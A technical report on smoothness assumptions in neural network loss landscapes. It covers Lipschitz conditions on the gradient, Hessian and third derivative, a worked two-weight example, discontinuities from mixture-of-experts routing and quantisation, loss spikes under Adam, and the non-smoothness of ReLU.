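# Smoothness and Hessian Symmetry of Neural Network Loss Functions

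## The smoothness assumptions and what each one says

In the theory of neural network training, a smoothness assumption is a limit on how quickly the training loss, or one of its derivatives, can change as the network's parameters (its weights and biases) change. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data. Training lowers the loss, usually by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss at the current parameters and takes a small step downhill. The computed slope is exact only at the start of the step. If the slope changes too much before the step ends, the loss can rise, so most theorems about gradient descent assume a limit on that change.

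For fixed training data, the loss is a function f(θ), called the loss landscape, where θ is the vector of all d parameters. The conditions below all concern smoothness in the parameters, not in the network's inputs.

### Derivatives and the Taylor expansion

The gradient ∇f(θ) is the vector of first partial derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian ∇²f(θ) is the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a unit vector v, vᵀ∇²f(θ)v is the curvature of the loss along v. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the greatest curvature in any direction and is called the sharpness. The third derivative tensor ∇³f(θ) is the d × d × d array with entries ∂³f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ. It gives the rate at which the Hessian changes with the parameters.

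The Taylor expansion combines these derivatives to predict the loss after a step δ:

f(θ + δ) = f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(θ)δ + ⅙ ∇³f(θ)[δ, δ, δ] + …

Here ∇³f(θ)[δ, δ, δ] is the sum of all entries of the tensor, with the (i, j, k) entry multiplied by δᵢδⱼδₖ. Stopping after the gradient term gives the linear approximation, and stopping after the Hessian term gives the quadratic one. Several of the conditions below amount to bounds on the errors of these approximations.

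### The conditions in order

A function is Lipschitz with constant C if moving its argument a distance r changes its value by at most Cr. Most smoothness conditions apply this kind of bound to the loss or one of its derivatives.

Continuity is a weaker assumption. It means that small enough changes in the parameters produce arbitrarily small changes in the loss. A continuous loss also attains a minimum on every closed, bounded set of parameters. But continuity doesn't limit how fast the loss can change. For example, √|x| is continuous, but it gets arbitrarily steep near zero.

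A locally Lipschitz loss has a bounded rate of change near every point, though the bound may differ from point to point. By Rademacher's theorem, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states in this setting, such a function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, such as a curve in the plane. At those points, a proof can use a set of candidate gradients instead. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) uses conservative gradients, which are set-valued, obey the chain rule along curves, and equal the ordinary gradient almost everywhere.

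An *L-smooth* loss has a Lipschitz gradient:

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

If the loss is twice differentiable, this is the same as every eigenvalue of the Hessian lying between −L and L, as Sutherland (2025) proves in *Optimization*, a set of lecture notes. The linear approximation then errs by at most ½L‖δ‖². Substituting the gradient descent step δ = −η∇f(θ), where η is the step size, gives the descent lemma:

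f(θ − η∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The loss therefore falls at every step with 0 < η < 2/L, unless the gradient is already zero. If the loss also has a lower bound, the sum of these decreases is finite, so the gradient must shrink towards zero. In practice, networks often train at the limit, in a regime researchers call the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near 2/η while the loss falls unevenly.

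L-smoothness does not require the Hessian to exist everywhere. For example, half the square of the ReLU, max(0, x)²/2, has gradient max(0, x), which is Lipschitz with constant 1, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A *twice continuously differentiable* loss has a continuous Hessian, which is symmetric because the mixed derivatives agree. The difference between the gradients at two points equals the average Hessian on the segment between the points times the displacement. *Flatland* (2026) uses all these properties in a proof that relates the step size to the sharpness at the point where gradient descent converges. A continuous Hessian need not be bounded over all parameter settings, so it guarantees only a locally Lipschitz gradient. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) shows that sums, products and composition preserve this property, so a network inherits it from its parts.

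A loss with a *Lipschitz Hessian* satisfies

‖∇²f(θ) − ∇²f(θ′)‖ ≤ L₂‖θ − θ′‖

in the spectral norm, the norm that measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector. For a three-times differentiable loss, this amounts to a bounded third derivative: |∇³f(θ)[u, v, w]| ≤ L₂ for all directions u, v, w of length one. The quadratic approximation then errs by at most (L₂/6)‖δ‖³, a standard bound that *Krylov Cubic Regularized Newton* (2024) takes as its starting point. It also follows that a direction with curvature λ > 0 keeps positive curvature for at least a distance λ/L₂. If L₂ = 0 the loss must be quadratic. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) adds a practical caution: the condition is informative only over distances where L₂ times the distance is much smaller than L, since otherwise the bound on the Hessian itself already limits how much the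 Hessian can change.

A *third-order smooth* loss has a third derivative that is Lipschitz with constant L₃. *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives one error bound for every order. If the nth derivative along every straight line is Lipschitz with constant Lₙ, the nth-order Taylor approximation errs by at most Lₙ/(n+1)! times the distance to the power n+1. For n = 3 and a step δ, the error is at most (L₃/24)‖δ‖⁴. *Third-order Smoothness Helps* (Yu, Xu and Gu, 2017) uses the condition to escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. The method compares two opposite steps along a direction of negative curvature and keeps the one with the lower loss. In one of the two directions, the gradient and cubic terms together do not raise the loss, so only the fourth-order error limits the step length.

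An *analytic* loss equals its own Taylor series in a neighbourhood of every point. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the networks behind language models, are analytic in their parameters when their activation functions are analytic, as tanh and GELU are. The paper concludes that, for any two different prompts, the parameter settings that give both the same final internal representation have measure zero. On an analytic loss, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, either converges to a single critical point or diverges to infinity. Infinite differentiability does not guarantee this. *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (Gruen, 2024) cites the known example of "Mexican hat"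 functions, on which gradient flow approaches an entire circle without converging to any point on it.

### A loss with two weights

A network with one input x, two weights and no activation function outputs abx. Train it by squared error on the single example x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2,

always with its arguments here, to keep it apart from the constant L. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, describe this kind of problem as a canonical model for the study of large steps. All its derivatives fit in a small table.

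| Order | Derivatives of L(a, b) |
|---|---|
| First | ∂/∂a: b(ab − 1); ∂/∂b: a(ab − 1) |
| Second | ∂²/∂a²: b²; ∂²/∂b²: a²; ∂²/∂a∂b and ∂²/∂b∂a: 2ab − 1 |
| Third | ∂³/∂a²∂b: 2b; ∂³/∂a∂b²: 2a; ∂³/∂a³ and ∂³/∂b³: 0 |
| Fourth | ∂⁴/∂a²∂b²: 2; all others, apart from reorderings of this one: 0 |

The Hessian entries a² and b² grow without limit, so the gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole plane for any constant L. The third derivatives 2a and 2b also grow without limit, so the Hessian is not Lipschitz there for any constant L₂. But the fourth derivative is constant, and a bounded fourth derivative makes the third derivative Lipschitz, a standard step that *Higher-Order Accelerated Methods for Faster Non-Smooth Optimization* (2019) states as a lemma. The two-weight loss is therefore third-order smooth everywhere, with L₃ = 3 when measured along straight lines.

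A short calculation makes this concrete. The minima are the points with ab = 1. Start at one of them and raise both weights by t:

L(a + t, b + t) = ½(a + b)²t² + (a + b)t³ + ½t⁴.

At (1, 1) with t = 0.1, the three terms are 0.02, 0.002 and 0.00005. At (10, 0.1) with the same t, they are about 0.51, 0.0101 and 0.00005. The quadratic approximation omits the last two terms, so its error is about five times larger at the second minimum. The cubic approximation omits only the last term, so its error is the same everywhere. The sharpness differs even more. For losses of the form l(xy), Gan (2026) derives a formula in *Product-Stability* that here gives a² + b² at every minimum, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

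On a closed, bounded, convex region, each condition implies the ones before it, because every continuous derivative has a largest value there. An analytic loss on such a region therefore satisfies all the other conditions in the list. These implications do not all hold on the whole plane.

### Two ambiguous names

In analysis, a smooth function has derivatives of every order, while in optimisation it has a Lipschitz gradient. The two-weight loss meets only the first definition, and half the squared ReLU meets only the second.

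"Third-order smoothness" is more confusing, because authors use it for two different conditions. Carmon, Yu and their co-authors mean that the third derivative is Lipschitz. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025), a thesis on training across many machines, uses the term to mean that the second derivative is Lipschitz, so the third is in effect bounded.

| Condition | Counting the Lipschitz derivative | Counting the bounded derivative |
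|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gradient | first-order smooth | second-order smooth |
| Lipschitz Hessian | second-order smooth | third-order smooth |
| Lipschitz third derivative | third-order smooth | fourth-order smooth |

*Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also uses the meaning in the right-hand column, defining third-order smoothness by a cubic bound on how far the loss can exceed its quadratic approximation. Neither meaning implies the other. The two-weight loss has a Lipschitz third derivative but not a Lipschitz Hessian. The function |x|³/6 has a Lipschitz second derivative, |x|, but its third derivative jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it is not Lipschitz. From here on, this report uses "third-order smooth" only with the meaning in the middle column.

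If every entry of the third derivative tensor is at most Q in size, the Hessian is Lipschitz, but its constant can exceed Q by a factor that depends on the number of parameters, d. Patel omits this factor and presents the bound on the entries as equivalent to a Lipschitz constant of Q. If all d³ entries equal Q, the Hessian can change at a rate of d^(3/2)·Q, which for a million parameters is a billion times Q.

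### Everywhere, almost everywhere, on a region, along the path

Many convergence theorems assume one constant that holds at every parameter setting. Such a constant often exists for models that are linear in their parameters. For logistic regression on a data point z, Patel bounds the gradient, Hessian and third derivative by ‖z‖, ‖z‖² and ‖z‖³, whatever the parameters. Multiplying two weights together is enough to lose these global bounds, as L(a, b) shows.

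On a bounded region, the two-weight loss is L-smooth. L is 28 where |a| and |b| are at most 3, and 2701 where they are at most 30. A proof that uses such a constant must also show that training stays inside the region. One traditional way is to use a method that never raises the loss, so that the parameters remain in the set where the loss is at most its initial value. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (Patel and Varner, 2024) calls the matching condition level-set Lipschitz continuity and places it between the global and local versions. The two-weight loss fails this condition too, since any such set contains the whole curve ab = 1, which is unbounded. Adding a penalty proportional to a² + b² would make these sets bounded and restore the constant.

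Local Lipschitz continuity of the gradient is a weak basis for a convergence theorem if nothing keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Patel and Varner report constructed losses with locally Lipschitz gradients on which standard optimization methods make the loss diverge while the gradient stays away from zero.

A condition that holds *almost everywhere* can fail only on a set of measure zero, but that set can matter. For example, |x| has second derivative 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where its gradient jumps from −1 to 1. A bound on the Hessian almost everywhere therefore does not bound the change in the gradient. ReLU kinks cause this problem, and random initialisation does not remove it. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for their analytic networks, the parameters after any finite number of gradient steps avoid a given measure-zero set with probability one. But their argument covers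 only the endpoints of each step, and a step from 0.1 to −0.1 still passes through zero.

The weakest smoothness assumption applies only along the path that training takes. The descent lemma needs its constant to hold only on the segment between consecutive parameter vectors, so *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) requires a Lipschitz gradient only on a convex set containing both. *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods* (Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues, 2024) replaces L with a quantity that depends only on the loss along that segment. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) adopts this quantity for neural networks on the ground that global bounds are often too pessimistic. This approach is somewhat circular, because the segment depends on the step size and the safe step size depends on the segment.

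For the two-weight loss, a path condition can guarantee that a single step lowers the loss, but it cannot settle whether a larger step size will lower it over several steps. At (3, 1) the loss is 2 and the gradient is (2, 6). With η = 0.1 the next point is (2.8, 0.4), and the curvature along the step falls from 11.2 to about 7.8. Using 11.2 as the curvature bound, the descent lemma guarantees a drop of at least 1.76, and the actual drop is 1.99. With η = 0.3 the lemma guarantees no drop, and the loss rises to 4.26. It then falls to 0.74 and 0.013 over the next two steps.

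That recovery is typical of this loss. Liang and Montúfar derive the exact step size below which gradient descent converges from almost every starting point. Their formula gives about 0.44 near (3, 1) and about 0.004 near (30, 10). This threshold shrinks towards zero as the starting weights grow, so no fixed step size works for all starting points.

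## Whether small parameter changes can cause large loss changes

In an ordinary network, a small enough change in the weights always causes a small change in the loss. How small the weight change must be depends on the network, and it can be tiny for a deep network with large weights. A loss without jumps can still produce the cliffs, spikes and sudden drops that researchers have reported in training. True jumps require a feature such as a part of the network that makes an all-or-nothing choice or divides by a quantity that can reach zero.

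### Why the loss is continuous

A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to each entry. An error function such as squared error then compares the last layer's output with the target. Each of these operations is locally Lipschitz. Multiplication and addition are polynomials in the weights and inputs, and ReLU and tanh are Lipschitz with constant 1. GELU has a maximum slope of about 1.13, and *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) divides it by that number to reduce its constant to 1.

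If one map multiplies a change by at most C₁ and the next by at most C₂, the two together multiply it by at most C₁C₂, so a composition of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses this rule to bound how strongly a network responds to changes in its input, and the rule also applies to changes in the weights. The constants hold only near a given weight setting, so the loss is locally Lipschitz. Self-attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different words, has no global Lipschitz constant in its inputs. It is still locally Lipschitz because it consists of products and a softmax (a smooth function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1).

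Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) explain in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that the output of a ReLU network is a piecewise polynomial in the weights, with degree at most the number of layers. The pieces meet without a jump because the ReLU is continuous.

### A bound from the layer norms

Take a network with L layers and no biases,

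f(x) = M_L σ(M_{L−1} … σ(M₁x)),

where σ has Lipschitz constant 1 and σ(0) = 0, and suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most R. The vector that enters layer ℓ then has length at most R^(ℓ−1)‖x‖. Changing M_ℓ by Δ_ℓ changes that layer's result by at most ‖Δ_ℓ‖R^(ℓ−1)‖x‖, and the L − ℓ layers above can multiply the change by at most R^(L−ℓ). The output therefore changes by at most R^(L−1)‖Δ_ℓ‖‖x‖, whichever layer changed. Changing the layers one at a time and adding up the effects gives

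‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖ ≤ R^(L−1) ‖x‖ (‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δ_L‖),

as long as the norms stay below R throughout. Multiplying by the local Lipschitz constant of the error function turns this into a bound on the loss.

If ‖x‖ = 1 and every layer changes by the same small amount, the bound on the output is L·R^(L−1) times that amount:

| Largest layer norm | 2 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
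| R = 1.1 | 2.2 | 24 | 5,336 |
| R = 2 | 4 | 5,120 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The growth is linear in depth when R = 1 and exponential when R > 1. Gonon and colleagues give similar bounds in terms of the largest change in any single weight. Their bounds also contain R^(L−1), where R is a different matrix norm, and factors for the network's width.

### How loose the bound is

The bound is loose partly because very different weights can compute the same function. The network abx has the same output at (a, b) = (1, 1) as at (100, 0.01). For x = 1, the bound on the change in output between these two settings is 9,999, but the actual change is zero. The bound grows without limit as the second setting moves further along the curve ab = 1. Gonon and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output and measuring how much those products change. In the example, the only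 product is ab, which is 1 at both settings, so their bound is zero. Their bound holds between any two settings in which no weight has switched sign, and it covers ReLU networks with pooling and skip connections, but not attention.

The other source is depth, because the product of norms assumes that each layer stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most, which rarely happens. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with measured slopes for changes in the input. On a small ReLU classifier with two inputs, the product was 389, while the largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 in a search over a million points across the whole input region. On ResNet50, a deep image classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope they measured. The product was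 already around 10²⁷ before training, which they attribute to depth.

Newhouse and colleagues found something similar in transformers with 145 million parameters. They capped the norm of every weight matrix during training to compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. With the cap at 1, the bound was 10, but the model predicted only 21.2% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the cap to 16, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in that model exceeded 160. This suggests that the network operates very far from the worst case, although the maximum activation isn't itself a Lipschitz constant.

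Both experiments concern changes in the input, but they are also relevant to changes in the weights. A change in an early layer's weights reaches the output only through the later layers, and the same norms limit how much those layers can amplify it. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is enough to prove that a network is continuous, but it is too large to give a useful estimate of how far the weights can move before the loss changes noticeably.

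### Networks whose losses do jump

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each input. Under top-k routing, the model runs only the k highest-scoring experts. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) point out that this selection is discontinuous in the router's parameters, because when scores are nearly tied, a tiny parameter change can replace one expert with another.

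For example, suppose expert A always outputs 1, expert B always outputs −1, and the target is 1. The router has one parameter, w, and sends the input x to A when x is greater than w and to B otherwise. The squared-error loss on x, with the usual factor of one half, is 0 when w is below x and 2 when w is above it. The derivative of the loss is zero on both sides, so it gives gradient descent no information about the jump.

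With n training examples at different values of x, the average loss is a step function with n steps, each of height 2/n. If x is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 2w, which is continuous. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives general conditions under which averaging over inputs makes the expected loss continuous. The main requirement is that a small change in the parameters switches experts for only a small fraction of inputs. The loss on a finite training set still has steps, but they shrink as the set grows.

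Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, study the same jumps as the input varies. The jumps occur where the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores are equal. This set has measure zero, but the paper proves that an input following a random walk will cross it with probability one, and that the first crossing almost surely involves a tie between just two experts.

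Training often crosses these boundaries. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-layer mixture-of-experts language model with reinforcement learning and found that each update changed about 10% of the active experts for the same response. Their earlier training algorithm relied on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token. These ratios fluctuated so much that training converged properly only when they were computed with the old routing. The probability of a whole response was much steadier, and an algorithm that used only this probability didn't need to reuse the old routing. The experiment doesn't separate the jumps caused by switching experts from the continuous effect of changing the weights.

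Letting experts enter gradually can remove the jumps. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces top-k selection with a ReLU, so an expert's weight in the output is zero when it becomes active. The paper calls the result fully differentiable, although the ReLU still has a kink at that point. Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-k routing but blend in experts whose scores are close to the cutoff. They report a continuous output and better performance on language and vision tasks.

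Quantisation, which stores each weight as a multiple of a fixed step, also creates jumps. Suppose the two-weight loss L(a, b) rounds a to the nearest 0.1, with b = 1. As a moves from 1.049 to 1.051, the stored value goes from 1.0 to 1.1 and the loss from 0 to 0.005. These jumps are easier to control than those from routing. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, so any Lipschitz bound for the unrounded network also limits the error from rounding, and Gonon and colleagues name quantisation as one use of their bound. Every computer rounds the weights to some precision, so continuity is a property of the ideal loss that the computer approximates.

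A third kind of discontinuity comes from normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. For a single weight, w/|w| is 1 when w is positive and −1 when it is negative. With several weights, the result can point in any direction, however close the weights are to zero. Most implementations therefore compute w/√(w² + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. This function is continuous, but its slope at zero is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, and the curvature nearby is larger still. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official code for LipsFormer, a transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, sets ε to zero in one of its normalisation steps, which may make such a bound impossible.

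Finally, a network's error rate can be discontinuous even when the network itself is continuous. On 1,000 examples, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.001, and it stays constant until the two highest class scores for some example cross. Training therefore uses a continuous substitute such as cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

### Slices through the losses of large models

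At a jump, the loss changes by some fixed amount however small the step, whereas on a steep slope the change shrinks towards zero with the step. A reader cannot tell the two apart from a graph drawn from a handful of points, and the choice of score can make a slope look like a jump.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give a good example. They took chat versions of Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and moved the weights along a random direction. At each distance they tested the model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, and marked each answer right or wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B the coding scores were as follows, where α is the typical change in a single weight:

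| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

The mathematics score stayed at exactly 0.84 up to α = 0.0015. The paper describes the shape as a basin, flat inside with steep edges, and reports that it widens with model size. The basin was barely visible at 0.5 billion parameters and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion as at 7 billion.

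When the authors scored Qwen2.5-7B by the likelihood it gave to the correct answers, the slice was smooth. Much of the basin's shape must therefore come from marking answers right or wrong, since a probability can fall a long way before the model's answer changes. The authors argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because inside the basin the model often reworded its response and still reached the right answer. In either case, the steep edge appears in the right-or-wrong score, and the likelihood slice shows no sign of a jump in the loss used in training.

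The distances are also larger than they look, because changing each of 7 billion weights by 0.006 moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 500. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction of the same length as the random ones. Along it, every score for every model collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, which they compare to a cliff. Random directions are therefore a poor guide to the worst case. But the graph has no points between zero and the collapse, so it doesn't show how steep the fall is.

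### Cliffs in recurrent networks

The word "cliff" has an older use in work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. *On the Difficulty of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) plots the error of a single recurrent unit run for 50 steps and shows a steep wall in it. A gradient descent step taken at the wall can be so large that it undoes earlier progress.

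A version without an activation function starts from 1 and multiplies by the same weight w fifty times, so its output is w⁵⁰. With target 1, the loss (w⁵⁰ − 1)²/2 is 0 at w = 1, about 0.49 at w = 0.9, and about 6,770 at w = 1.1. The derivative of the output at w = 1.1 is 50 × 1.1⁴⁹, or 5,336, which matches the table of bounds above. The layer-norm bound is exact here because all fifty layers are the same and their contributions to the derivative have the same sign.

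The gradient of the loss at w = 1.1 is about 620,000, so a gradient step with η = 0.01 sends w to about −6,200. But the loss is a polynomial, so it has derivatives of every order, and changing w by a millionth at that point changes the loss by only about 0.6. Gradient clipping, which Pascanu and his co-authors proposed, relies on sufficiently small steps causing small changes in the loss. It limits the length of the gradient before each step. With a limit of 1, w moves from 1.1 to 1.09 and the loss falls to about 2,700. If the loss had a jump, clipping could not guarantee a small change, because even a very short step could cross the jump.

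### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training, usually followed by a recovery. Because it is a change over training time, it depends on the optimiser as well as on the shape of the loss function.

Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, recorded spikes in three kinds of network: a small tanh network, a ReLU network trained on 1,000 images, and VGG-11, a larger image classifier. In the close-ups of the first two, the loss rose while the sharpness was above 2/η and fell once it dropped below. They reproduce the pattern with a polynomial in two variables,

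f(x, y) = (50x + 200)y² − x + 5, for x > −4.

While y is small, gradient descent lowers f by increasing x. But the curvature in the y direction is 100x + 400, so the valley narrows as x increases. With η = 0.004, the curvature passes the limit of 2/η = 500 at x = 1. From there y overshoots by more at each step and the loss climbs. Once f exceeds 9, gradient descent moves x back towards the wider part of the valley, and y settles again. The authors say this model accounts for the rise of a spike but not for how quickly real networks recover.

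Starting from (3, 1) with η = 0.3, the two-weight loss also rose and then recovered, and a similar example shows why. In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) minimise (θ₁θ₂)² from the point (−0.1, 10), where the limit on the step size is 0.01. With η = 0.011, the first step raises the loss from 1 to 1.44. The first weight keeps growing in magnitude for a while, but each step also shrinks the second weight slightly. Once the second weight falls below about 9.5, the steps become stable.

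Loss can spike even when the curvature is constant. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, tested Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, on the function θ²/2. Its Hessian is 1 everywhere and its third derivative is zero, so it meets every smoothness condition in this report with the best possible constants. Gradient descent converges on this function for any step size below 2, but Adam produced spikes at far smaller step sizes.

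The spikes occur because Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. As θ approaches zero, the gradients and this average shrink, so the effective step size grows. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the theoretical limit on the effective step size is 38, and the spikes began at almost exactly that value. The gradients then grow again, but the running average responds slowly, so the steps stay too large for some time. Bai and colleagues find signs of the same mechanism in networks up to the size of large transformers, and making the average respond faster reduced the spikes.

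Large training runs have other sources of spikes too. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, observed spikes when the batch size increased. The step size increased at the same time, while Adam's average still reflected the old gradients. These spikes disappeared within a few steps. The paper also reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 spikes in training. Its developers handled them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch that had set off the spike. Each point on such a training curve usually comes from a different batch, and therefore from a slightly different loss function, so a large change between points need not mean that any single loss function is steep.

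### Sudden drops over time

Training curves can also stay flat for a long time and then fall abruptly. The two-weight loss does this under gradient flow. Start with both weights equal to 0.0001. They stay equal, and each follows da/dt = a(1 − a²). The product of the weights is u = a², which obeys the logistic equation

du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

with solution u(t) = 1/(1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t)), where u₀ = 10⁻⁸. The loss is (u − 1)²/2.

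| Time | a² | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.500 |
| 6.9 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10.3 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

It takes about 9.2 time units for a² to reach one half, but only about 2.2 to go from 0.1 to 0.9. In those 2.2 units, the loss falls by 80% of its starting value. If the starting weights were a hundred times smaller, a² would take about 13.8 units to reach one half, but would still go from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 2.2.

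The loss does not change abruptly as a function of the weights. Along the path, the gradient's length never exceeds 0.55, and the Hessian's eigenvalues stay between −1 and 2. The wait occurs because the path starts next to a saddle point at a = b = 0, where the gradient is nearly zero. The weights grow exponentially from there, but they start so small that their growth stays unnoticeable for a long time.

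"Grokking" is the best-known measured case of abrupt learning. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. It reached almost perfect accuracy on these in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect. The rise took hundreds of thousands of steps, but it looks sudden partly because the graph's time axis is logarithmic. The curve also shows accuracy on equations outside the training set, so it is very weak evidence about the smoothness of the training loss.

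Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how much better language models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a measure of how well the models use what they have already read. This measure improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the training loss curve had a visible bump over the same period. During that period the models formed induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. This is good evidence that a specific ability can appear within a short part of training. It doesn't establish how steep the loss was, because that depends on how far the weights moved during the drop, which a graph of loss against tokens doesn't show.

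## How ReLU kinks break the gradient condition

The slope of the ReLU, max(0, u), jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, which can make the gradient of a network's loss jump too. Where this happens, the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant on any region around the kink, however small, whereas the gradient of the two-weight loss L(a, b) has one on every bounded region.

### Activation functions by smoothness

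For each common activation function, the table gives the lowest derivative that jumps and the largest absolute values of the second and third derivatives.

| Activation | Formula | Lowest derivative that jumps | Largest second derivative | Largest third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, u) | first, from 0 to 1 | does not exist at 0 | does not exist at 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | u if u > 0, otherwise αu | first, from α to 1 | does not exist at 0 | does not exist at 0 |
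| Squared ReLU | max(0, u)² | second, from 0 to 2 | 2 | does not exist at 0 |
| Cubed ReLU | max(0, u)³ | third, from 0 to 6 | grows without limit | 6 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᵘ) | none | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| SiLU | u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) | none | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GELU | u times the normal distribution function at u | none | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| tanh | tanh(u) | none | 0.77 | 2 |

The last four functions are analytic. Cubed ReLU has no jump until its third derivative. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, use it in a toy example for a theorem that assumes a Lipschitz gradient and a Lipschitz Hessian. The example can meet those conditions only on a bounded region.

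Most open-weight language models use smooth activations. The Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models in the basin experiment use SiLU, and Google's Gemma 3 (2025) uses GELU. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) uses squared ReLU. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) use a form of SiLU but clip some of its inputs to a fixed range, which reintroduces kinks.

ReLU remains common in image classifiers. It can also express other operations with kinks, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. The absolute value |u| equals ReLU(2u) − u, and the maximum of two numbers can be written using the absolute value. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several values, therefore has kinks regardless of the activation function used with it.

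### One neuron with no finite constant

Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, gives a counterexample with a single neuron. It has a weight w and a bias b, receives one input x, and has the loss

½(max(0, wx + b) − y)².

For x = 1 and y = 1, the neuron's input to the ReLU is s = w + b. Where s is negative, the neuron outputs 0, the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero. Where s is positive, the loss is ½(s − 1)² and the gradient is (s − 1, s − 1). As s falls towards 0, this gradient approaches (−1, −1), which has length √2. The gradient's length therefore jumps between 0 and √2 across the activation boundary w + b = 0.

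Now start on that line and move both parameters up by ε to reach one point, and down by ε to reach another. The two points are 2√2·ε apart, and their gradients differ by √2(1 − 2ε). The ratio of gradient change to distance is (1 − 2ε)/(2ε):

| ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient change divided by distance | 4 | 49 | 499 | 499,999 |

An L-smooth loss needs one number L at least as large as every such ratio, and here no number is large enough.

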